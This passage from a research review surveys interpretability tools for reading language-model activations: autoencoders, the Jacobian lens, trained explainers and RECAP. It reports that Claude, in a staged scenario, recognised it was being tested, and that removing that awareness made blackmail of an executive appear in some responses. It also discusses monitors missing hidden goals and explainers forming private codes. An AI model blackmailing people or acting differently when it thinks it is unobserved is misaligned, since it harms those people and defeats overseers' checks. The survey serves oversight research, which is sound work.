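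NLAs also require a lot of compute. Raising the FVE of an NLA for Gemma 3 27B from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and the verbalizer generates hundreds of tokens for every activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. This worked well when Qwen had invented a record and the evidence was spread over the whole passage, but badly for models with a secret word, which showed up mainly at the start of the reply.

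Longer training does not reliably improve descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 training runs for 500 steps each. Every test score rose sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, and the NLAs kept getting better at revealing secret words and naming concepts that the researchers had injected. But they got worse at identifying the period of a book and at naming a plausible method behind Qwen's answer to a mathematics problem when Qwen had written no working.

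Bazzani and Mossing suggest that such information does little to help rebuild the activation, so the verbalizer gradually replaces it with details that help more, such as the nearby wording. If so, training an NLA until its reconstruction stops improving could produce a worse auditing tool than an earlier checkpoint from the same run.

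## The Jacobian lens: a computed readout with no trained explainer

A trained explainer can learn to write things that the activation doesn't contain. One way to avoid this is to use no explainer and instead calculate a list of words from the target model's own weights.

### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

A language model makes its prediction by multiplying its last activation by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix *W*_U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same step to an activation *h*ₗ from the middle of the network:

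logit lens(*h*ₗ) = softmax(*W*_U norm(*h*ₗ))

where "norm" is the model's usual rescaling. The result is what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. That is a fair approximation near the end of the network, where there is little left to add. It fails in early layers because later layers also change how the residual stream encodes things. The direction for "spider" a third of the way through need not be the direction that produces the word "spider" at the end.

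*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, shows this with Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, and the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers it examined, the logit lens gave filler words such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" appeared at layer 29.

An obvious fix is to fit a correction for each layer. The tuned lens does this by training a linear map to match the model's final prediction, but this makes it favour the final answer over intermediate steps. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tested it on a prompt that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers with "red" after working out "Mars". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the network onward, and ranked "Mars" lower at best.

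### A table of slopes

Gurnee and colleagues' own correction, the Jacobian lens, isn't trained to predict anything. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. If a calculation turns two numbers into two others, its Jacobian has four entries, each giving the rate at which one output changes when one input rises very slightly. Here the input is an activation in layer *l* at token position *t*, and the output is the final activation at the same position or a later one, *t′*. The layers in between are nonlinear, so the slopes differ from prompt to prompt, and the lens uses their average:

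*J*ₗ = average over prompts, *t* and *t′* ≥ *t* of  ∂*h*_final,*t′* / ∂*h*ₗ,*t*

Jacobian lens(*h*ₗ) = softmax(*W*_U norm(*J*ₗ*h*ₗ))

Suppose a toy model has activations of two numbers, and the final two are simply the scores for "spider" and "eight". In a middle layer, the second number, *h*₂, carries the concept of a spider. These are its slopes on three prompts:

| Prompt | Effect of *h*₂ on "spider" | Effect of *h*₂ on "eight" |
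|---|---|---|
| A question about the animal's legs | 1 | 3 |
| A question about the animal's name | 3 | 0 |
| A story set in a garden | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 1 |

If *h*₁ raises "eight" by 2 and leaves "spider" unchanged on every prompt, the averaged Jacobian has rows (0, 2) and (2, 1). Applied to the activation (0, 1), it gives "spider" a score of 2 and "eight" a score of 1. The logit lens would take (0, 1) as the scores and rank "eight" first, as would a Jacobian from the first prompt alone, which gives (1, 3). On any one prompt, a concept pushes the model toward whatever that prompt calls for. Those effects vary between prompts and mostly average out, while the tendency to make the model say the concept's own name at some point recurs.

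Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, though ten passages were enough to beat the other two lenses. The result is one matrix per layer, which they compute once and can apply to any activation. Each row of *W*_U*J*ₗ is a direction in activation space that corresponds to one token, so one can intervene on single words.

Including later positions also improves the lens. Anthropic invited three outside commentaries, published as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In one, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind points out that a model reading "Michael Jordan" retrieves basketball immediately, before the fact is needed. The word "basketball" is unlikely to come next but likely to appear later in the text. Versions of the lens that ignored later positions scored only slightly better than the logit lens.

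On six sets of prompts with a known unspoken step, the Jacobian lens found that step more reliably than the other two lenses, though its margin over the logit lens was modest on two sets. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, which seems the right tradeoff for a tool meant to show what comes before the answer.

### Words in neither the prompt nor the output

On the Gemma prompt about webs, "spiders" appeared at layer 21, and the spider concept topped the list in layers 22 to 24, well before it appeared in the logit lens. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively deeper layers. Patching in a different value for each number changed the answer at about the depth where the lens had shown that number. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that the list contains "ERROR"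 when Claude reads code with a bug that nobody has mentioned.

Gurnee and colleagues call these representations verbalizable, meaning that they are ready to be put into words if needed. They chose their further experiments with global workspace theory in mind. The theory says that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and that information becomes available for speech and reasoning when it enters a small shared store that the other processes can read. The experiments don't depend on whether a model experiences anything, and the researchers take no position on that question.

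The main intervention swaps two words with lens directions *v*₁ and *v*₂. The researchers measure how much of each direction the activation contains, exchange the two amounts, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. To test how this affects what Claude reports, they told it to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". After they swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby", Claude said "Rugby".

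One test of silent reasoning used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, with the replacement chosen at random from the same category, the swap produced the answer that matched the replacement 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The direction for "spider" might contain some of the direction for "8", in which case the swap would edit the answer directly. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the intermediate word took effect earlier in the network, by a median of about 17%, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed "8".

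A second control tested whether any representation of the concept would work as well as these directions. The researchers found each concept's direction without the lens, by averaging activations on prompts about it and subtracting the average for other concepts. They then split this direction into a part that can be rebuilt from a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance in the report test and roughly 10–15% in the reasoning test.

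| What the researchers swapped | Report: new item among the top five outputs | Reasoning: new answer came first |
|---|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The lens part of the concept's direction | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of it | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the lens part held at its normal value | 0% | 6% |

The results in the report column partly follow from the method, since the lens picks out directions by their effect on the model's output. The method does not guarantee the results in the reasoning column, which are the study's best evidence that the model uses these representations to reason.

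The evidence for deliberate control is weaker. When Claude was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", "orange" topped the list partway through "crookedly". When it was told to work out 3² − 2, the list showed "nine" and then "seven". The target words almost never appeared without these instructions. But mentioning a concept in the prompt put it on the list in most trials, and an instruction to focus on it had only a modest further effect. Better evidence of control is that calling the concept irrelevant pushed it well below the level for a bare mention, although telling the model *not* to think about it barely helped suppress it.

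To test flexible reuse, the researchers made the same swap in prompts that asked different things about the same subject. When they replaced "France" with "China", Claude changed its answers about the capital, the language and the continent to match. Swaps worked far more often for countries, succeeding in 42 of 48 trials, than for months, animals or numbers. Swaps of number words never worked at normal strength. Across all four categories, 76 of 192 swaps worked at normal strength and 101 at double strength. Swaps tended to fail where the original word was only faintly present in the activation.

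### What the model does without them

At any one position, about 25 lens directions are typically active above chance. Together they explain at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. The number of separate ideas is smaller than 25, because many of the directions correspond to words that are near-synonyms. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at any point across all layers, and only one or two in a single layer.

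Much of what the model does seems to bypass this small part. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had been on the lens's list in both cases, so the lens can decode a word that the model doesn't use for the task.

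A model can also use information that doesn't appear on the list. Claude can break lines of text at a consistent width, which requires some record of their length, yet no numbers appeared on the list while it did so. When the researchers asked for the length, numbers appeared, and swapping numbers in the forties for those in the sixties changed Claude's answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not change where it broke the lines.

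They also removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position across a band of layers. They spared directions for words the model was about to output, so that the test would measure effects on reasoning rather than on output. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero. Multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and extracting answers from a passage were essentially unaffected. Performance on summarising, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on school mathematics problems held up much better when Claude could write out its working, presumably because the written steps substituted for the missing representations.

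Gurnee and colleagues describe the surviving tasks as automatic and the damaged ones as flexible, but they concede that they can't predict which group a new task will fall into. Answering trivia questions was among the damaged tasks, for instance, although they count simple factual recall as automatic. They even suggest that "automatic" could be defined by whether a task survives, which would make the finding that automatic tasks survive true by definition.

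### Outside opinions and open models

Nanda finds the evidence for some kind of working memory overwhelming, and reports that he has replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. But on some of the Qwen prompts, swapping the intermediate word worked about as well as swapping the answer, so this control is weaker evidence against a shortcut in Qwen than in Claude. He expects the lens to be moderately useful for suggesting hypotheses, with many false positives, and is less sure about the finer claims. Anthropic has released code for the method, and the website Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration on open models.

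Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, accept that some representations in these models are available for report and reasoning. They are less convinced that these representations form one connected system. Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens directions have unusually strong connections to later parts of the network, as a shared workspace would. But the lens selects directions that can influence the output, so we would expect them to have large effects inside the network too, even if each acts through a different route. This seems the most important objection to the word "workspace", though it doesn't cast doubt on the swap results.

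Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory, call the work a landmark. They also list differences from the brain, such as the lack of feedback loops within a single pass through the network. Their most useful contribution was a set of further tests. In one, the model gets a sentence that hints at a country without naming it, and an instruction to name either that country or a different one. Removing the country's lens direction from the earlier layers where the lens gives coherent words hardly affected the model's ability to name the country when instructed to, but made it name that country about five times as often when instructed to name a different one. Removing another country's direction instead had a significantly smaller effect.

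### What a list of single words leaves out

The lens has one direction per token, so it can't name a concept that takes several tokens. "Blackmail" shows up as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried to extend the vocabulary by averaging activations from passages that stop just before a chosen word. This let them swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, which changed the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German. But the new directions sometimes read out the model's answer instead of the steps toward it, as the tuned lens does. The lens's lists of words also don't show how the words relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to several different thoughts, and some lists are uninterpretable.

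In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens's readings are mostly noise. Either those layers hold nothing that the model could put into words, or they hold such content in a form that an averaged slope can't capture. An experiment that didn't use the lens suggests that the activations do change around that depth. Researchers fed the model blends of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers the activation followed the blend smoothly, but from about 38% of the way through the network it was close to the activation for one country or the other. The lens can't have created this boundary, but the layers before it could still hold content that the model could put into words.

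The most important limit for safety is that the lens can miss information the model uses but isn't ready to output. The line-breaking test shows that a well-practised computation may never appear on the list, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised misbehavior might not either. When signs of suspicion do appear on the list, they can be informative. In a staged scenario that tempts Claude to blackmail an executive, the list included "fake" and "fictional". Removing the directions for these words and related ones cut the share of responses in which Claude called the scenario a test from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180, though Claude still refused on ethical grounds in most of the altered responses.

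Gurnee and colleagues also gave the lens to an auditing agent and had it check 18 claims about six transcripts, most of which had appeared in the work on natural language autoencoders. On four of the six transcripts, it did about as well as an agent given the autoencoder's full-sentence descriptions. In the conversation where Claude unexpectedly answered in Russian, the agent with the lens found no Russian words before "vodka" and concluded that there was nothing Russian there. The agents were graded against the autoencoder's findings, so the grading could not have exposed errors in those findings. In the Russian case, though, the findings had led researchers to real faults in the training data, so the lens probably missed something.

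## The argument that explaining a network needs another learned model

The Jacobian lens can find a word in a network's activations that the network has not output, and it does so without a trained explainer. Some researchers still argue that the best way to explain a network is to train a second one to do it. Steinhardt (2025) makes this case in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*. He had also worked on LatentQA and predictive concept decoders, which put the idea into practice.

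### The case for training an explainer

Steinhardt was replying to two camps. Pragmatic researchers pick a measurable safety problem and use whatever helps with it. Ambitious researchers want to understand a network completely, from its smallest parts up. He thinks the pragmatic camp pays too little attention to how networks build complex things out of simple ones, and that the ambitious approach "feels very indirect and potentially impossible". He proposes choosing a task that an AI system can't do well without learning about a network's internals, such as predicting what an intervention will do. Researchers would then train a system on a lot of data for that task, and design it so people can read what it has learned.

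Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. What a network learns is too intricate for people to explain with tools designed case by case.
2. Methods that improve with more data and computation tend to overtake methods that people design by hand.
3. Predicting a network's behavior from its activations is a task with right answers, and an explainer can do it well only by learning something true about the network's internals.
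4. So researchers should train explainers on tasks like this one.

Steinhardt is more cautious in the essay than this list suggests. On intricacy, he says only that much of what happens in a network is "highly compositional" and that efficient explanations will have to exploit this. Huang and colleagues make the stronger claim, that explaining networks by hand "is not scalable", in the paper on predictive concept decoders. The claim about data and computation comes from Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which Steinhardt mentions only "on a more aesthetic note". Huang and colleagues do defend the third step outright, arguing that researchers can check an assistant's predictions against what the model does, so the assistant's "competence implies understanding". Steinhardt calls a trained explainer the right approach, but he doesn't claim that nothing else could work.

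### Every method is partly learned

If a probe counts as a learned model, then almost everyone already agrees with the conclusion. The methods differ in how much people decide and how much training supplies:

| Method | What people choose | What training supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The property and the labelled examples | A direction or a small matrix |
| Image generator | The unit to excite and a few penalties | Knowledge of what photographs look like |
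| Sparse autoencoder | The size of the dictionary and how sparse it should be | The directions |
| Activation oracle | The training questions and answers | A way of reading activations, added to everything a language model already knows |

Each activation in Llama 3.1 8B is a list of 4,096 numbers, so a yes-or-no linear probe for it has 4,097 trained numbers. A sparse autoencoder with 32,768 directions for the same model has about 268 million. An oracle for the model is a language model with 8 billion weights, although training adjusts only a small set of added weights.

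A method that learns more can find things nobody thought to look for, but it can also add more from its own training, as when a generator trained on photographs of whole objects draws whole objects. The disagreement is therefore about whether explaining a network requires a model so complex that it would also be hard to explain.

The label "hand-designed" is just as loose, since Huang and colleagues apply it to agents such as MAIA, which run on large language models. They object that these models were not trained for interpretability, and that an agent can therefore be only as good at interpretability as a general-purpose model is.

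### Intricacy and scale

When Sutton calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex", he is warning people not to build human ideas about space or objects into AI systems. That doesn't mean nobody can describe what a system has learned. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. They ought to be easier to understand than living things, which biologists are still working to explain.

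The evidence from closely studied networks is mixed. Othello-GPT seems to spread a few simple rules of play over hundreds of local detectors, which supports Steinhardt's argument. But the Jacobian lens, a simple method that uses one averaged matrix per layer, recovers intermediate steps of reasoning.

Potts also describes a more pessimistic view, which he doesn't share, that faithful explanations of complex systems become too complex for anyone to use. A trained explainer wouldn't solve this problem even if it could handle the complexity, because a person would still have to read its answer, and a short answer would have to leave most of the complexity out.

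The evidence on scale is also mixed. Huang and colleagues' decoder got better at most of their tests with more training text. On the most complicated Llama jailbreak, it began to detect the harmful content only after training on about 72 million tokens. But the encoder's concepts soon stopped improving, as did those in the other dictionaries the team trained to match the model's output. They suspect that matching the output may be too easy an objective. When they injected a concept into Llama's activations, an ordinary sparse autoencoder listed more directly relevant concepts than their encoder did.

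Natural language autoencoders have a similar problem, since longer training can improve the reconstruction while the text loses useful information. More computation improves whatever the training rewards, so the choice of target matters a good deal.

Predicting behavior looks like a better target than rebuilding activations. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of moral dilemmas, with or without a suggestion that the author was in the wrong. They trained a small network to edit the residual stream halfway through the model, so that the model would behave as if the suggestion had been added or removed. On a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters, an editor trained to match the model's next-token probabilities closed 47.8% of the gap in those probabilities. An editor trained to match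 the activations closed only 20.4%, and on a Gemma 4 model it could widen the gap. The comparison favors the first editor, because it was trained on the quantity being measured. Still, the result shows that an activation can look right by the usual measure and have the wrong effect.

### Testing explainers on ordinary behavior

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether current explainers help anyone predict what a model will do. The team included developers of both activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, so they had no obvious reason to want the tools to fail.

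They first needed a large supply of behaviors with known causes. Their pipeline, CHIVE, finds them in four steps:

1. **Sample.** The target model answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers, picks out unexpected behavior, and writes a yes-or-no question that detects it in a single answer.
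3. **Investigate.** An agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and measures how the rate of the behavior has changed. It runs about 10 to 15 such experiments, some of them to rule out rival explanations.
4. **Verify.** A language model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

One user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script containing a function, randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". When max is 10 and min is 2, the rounded product is between 0 and 9, so the function returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma described the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. Only 1 answer in 30 was wrong when the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", so Gemma seems to have based its answer on the parameter names rather than the arithmetic.

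From each investigation, Karvonen and colleagues took up to four claims that a particular edit would change the rate of the behavior by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the edit had moved the rate by at least 50 points and false if it had moved it by at most 15. They dropped everything in between, because 30 answers give only a rough estimate of a rate. These thresholds would sort some of the experiments on randomNum as follows:

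| Edit to the prompt | Wrong answers | Change in points | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | | |
| Rename the parameters "a" and "b" | 3% | 83 | true |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% | 43 | dropped |
| Rename the parameters "upper" and "lower" | 57% | 30 | dropped |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% | 13 | false |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93% | 7 | false |

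The false claims are hard to spot because the agent thought each one worth testing. Few people would guess that a comment explaining the parameters makes so little difference.

A language model then read a transcript and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to an oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. These are the AUROC scores on 1,294 claims about Gemma, for three different predictors:

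| What the predictor had | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Transcript and natural language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini much worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B. It also held when the researchers allowed more calls and tokens, and when they had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings.

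The tools changed the predictors' answers, sometimes for the better. Gemma had wrongly explained a fragment of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The autoencoder's descriptions repeated this idea at every token of the explanation and never mentioned the surrounding code. Opus correctly inferred that Gemma had memorised the association and would repeat it even without that code.

In another case, a user asked about streamers' goals without naming a channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus wrongly concluded that the default setting didn't matter.

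The tools' output usually mentioned both what the edit would change and the behavior, but almost never connected them. The descriptions that Opus chose to read stated the cause outright for only three of 479 true claims about Gemma. They contained less direct clues for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding these clues to a prediction based on the transcript raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

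### How much the null result covers

Karvonen and colleagues list several limits of the test. Anyone with access to the model could run the edited prompt instead of predicting the outcome, so the test is only a stand-in for cases where no such experiment exists. The predictors could read activations but not change them, because steering or patching would come close to running the experiment. The highest achievable score is unknown, since some outcomes may be unpredictable. All three tools read activations, but the link between a cause and a behavior may lie in the weights.

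The same kinds of tools had done well on models trained to keep a secret. Karvonen and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the difference. Narrow training leaves out-of-place content in the activations, such as "moon" in a conversation that never mentions it, and an auditor can look for that. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually in the prompt already, so nothing stands out.

One defence of these tools is that they suggest hypotheses, even if they can't confirm them. Karvonen and colleagues tested this defence on four behaviors that natural language autoencoders had helped to explain. They described each behavior to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, which had finished training before that work appeared, and asked for likely causes. Both models included the published cause in their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. For the unexpected replies in Russian, Opus 4.1's first guess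 was the faulty translated training data in nine out of ten attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have helped the models. A model also can't guess the cause of a behavior that nobody has noticed, and Karvonen and colleagues accept that the tools are useful for scanning large numbers of transcripts for oddities.

This counts against current explainers more than against Steinhardt's proposal. None of the three tools was trained to predict the effects of edits, which is close to the kind of task he recommends, and the study didn't include a predictive concept decoder. The result doesn't favour simpler methods either, because the sparse autoencoder did no better than the others. The predictor that read only the transcript was itself a very large learned model, so a learned model was useful here, but giving it access to the activations didn't help.

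### Training a model to predict itself

Karvonen and colleagues also used their claims as training data. They showed a model one of its own conversations and asked whether a given edit would change its behavior, then trained it to give the right answer. They used about 37,000 such questions for Qwen3-8B and about 40,000 for Qwen3.5-397B.

Both models improved substantially on new investigations, including ones based on conversations that an automated auditing program had staged. They also got better at judging whether a hint in the prompt had changed their answer, a kind of question they had never trained on. For example, some prompts ended with the user's opinion about who was in the wrong in a dispute. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said that removing the opinion would change its verdict. Afterwards it said so in 82% of the cases where this was true and 9% of those where it was false.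 On the new investigations, both trained models came within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training.

This is good evidence that behavior gives a usable training signal and that the training carries over to new situations, but much weaker evidence that competence implies understanding the model's internals. To test that, Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions about Qwen3-8B, and Qwen on questions about Llama. Each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The simplest explanation is that each had learned how the other tends to behave, without inspecting its internals. Belinda Li and colleagues had found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models on a narrower task, so the question is still open.

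The tests for privileged information showed that even explainers that read activations can answer from the text they recover. Successful prediction shows that an explainer has learned something about the model, but not where that knowledge came from.

Predicting behavior also proved different from explaining it. Karvonen and colleagues trained the models to write out the causes of their behavior, with mixed results. The explanations helped weaker language models predict the effects of edits but misled stronger ones, because they proposed specific experiments with great confidence and were often wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw the distinction more generally in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They write that most machine learning researchers are "in the prediction business", while interpretability researchers want to know what inside a network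 causes its predictions.

### Who explains the explainer?

An explainer with billions of weights is about as hard to understand as the model it describes. If we need a second network to explain the first, we seem to need a third to explain the second, and so on without end. The worry is also practical, because a fluent language model can easily produce explanations that are convincing but false. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) warn in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* that such explanations lead people to trust AI systems without good reason.

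The best answer to this argument is that one can check an explanation without understanding its author. Nobody knows how Claude Opus 4.6 came up with the idea that parameter names were causing Gemma's mistakes, but anyone can test this by renaming the parameters and counting the mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues make a similar point about their labels, which stay valid whichever model runs the investigation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define faithfulness by how well an explanation fits a model and require that an experiment could prove the explanation wrong, and neither condition depends on who or what wrote it.

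Im and colleagues used a trained editor to form a hypothesis, then tested it on the original model. The hypothesis was that much of the influence of the suggestion "the author is in the wrong" passed through unlikely places, the wording of the question and filler such as spaces and line breaks. When they patched activations at those tokens, the model's output moved toward what it would have been without the suggestion. They had removed the editor for this test, so one can accept the result without trusting the editor.

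So the regress stops, but only where an independent test exists. A reconstruction score isn't independent, because the reconstructor trains alongside the verbalizer and the two can develop private codes. Karvonen and colleagues used another learned model, a language model, to count the mistakes, but a person could read 30 answers and count them by hand.

There may be no clean experiment to test whether a network has an unspoken suspicion or a hidden aim. In that case, the only reason to believe an explainer is its record on questions that people can check. So far, explainers have a poor record on questions about ordinary behavior.

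### Training the target model to stay readable

A different response is to leave the explainer alone and change the model that it has to explain. Madsen and colleagues describe a long-standing division between researchers who think that only models designed to be explained can be explained, and those who try to explain finished models. Dingeto takes the first side with a method called RECAP. While the target model trains on text, small linear predictors read its activations at one layer and try to recover facts that the developers have chosen. Training adjusts the model and the predictors together to reduce

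*L* = *L*_text + *w* · *L*_facts

where *L*_text is the usual error in predicting the next token, *L*_facts is the predictors' error, and *w* sets how much the facts matter. The model therefore learns to keep the chosen facts where a linear probe can find them. Dingeto always measured success with new probes, in case the model and the original predictors had adapted to each other.

In small transformers trained on template stories, new probes recovered the chosen facts every time, and new verbalizers stated those facts correctly almost every time. Private codes didn't appear in any of these runs. Dingeto then continued the training of Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, and chose a list of words whose presence in the recent text should stay readable:

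| Chosen words | AUC of new probes | Added prediction error (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77–0.80 | |
| 64 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.010 |
| 512 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.14–0.20 |

An extra 0.010 nats means the model typically gives the right next token about 1% less probability, though the measurement was too noisy to show that the true increase was above zero. An extra 0.14 to 0.20 nats lowers that probability by 13% to 18%, which is a lot to give up for 512 words.

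The verbalizers improved much less than the probes. On Pythia, 44% of the words a new verbalizer reported were in the text, compared with 6% without RECAP. Dingeto therefore recommends using a probe to check what the verbalizer writes. To test this check against deliberate cheating, he replaced a true word in each description with the false word that harmed the reconstruction score least. This removed about 87% of the usual penalty for a false word. A probe on the RECAP model still distinguished true words from false ones with an AUC of 0.95, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

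RECAP shares a weakness with probing: someone has to choose the content beforehand. It gave no advantage for words that weren't on the list, and no developer can list the hidden goals a model might acquire. The readability also fades within a few hundred steps of further training unless the predictors stay in place, and adding it to a finished model requires training that model again.

Even a careful choice of content can go wrong. In one version with 512 words, the predictors learned to output "absent" every time. Their error was low because most words are absent from most passages, but new probes could recover nothing.

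RECAP's main limitation is that it shows what a model stores without showing whether the model uses it. Patching the chosen content barely changed Pythia's behavior, so a model could keep a readable record in one place and do its computation elsewhere. Dingeto acknowledges this, as well as the small size of the models. The method seems most promising for a short list of facts that a developer already wants to monitor.

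### Explanations that people can follow

Some researchers still want to understand networks in full, without having to trust another model's explanations. Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends this goal and cites progress in finding circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful. *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, an older forum post, doubts that computation is holding the field back. It argues that researchers have fully understood very few examples, and that anyone who learned to explain small circuits well would probably also see how to automate the work.

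That was a reasonable bet, but much work remains. Attribution graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only a minority of prompts, and even that required a very large learned dictionary.

The ambitious camp is right to look for circuits in one respect, since a circuit describes the links between concepts. A comment on *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* separates methods that find a network's variables from methods that find how it computes them, and puts the Jacobian lens in the first group. Oracles and natural language autoencoders mostly belong there too. In Karvonen and colleagues' test, the output of these tools named the relevant concepts but not the link between them.

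Steinhardt's proposal allows for this. He suggests that an explainer could pass on logical formulas instead of a list of concepts, which would let it state how one thing leads to another. He also suggests rewarding explainers for testable claims, or for how well people perform after reading their answers. The reward would have to depend on whether readers' predictions come true, because rewarding answers that readers find convincing could train explainers to give the kind of confident, mistaken explanations that misled the stronger models in Karvonen and colleagues' study.
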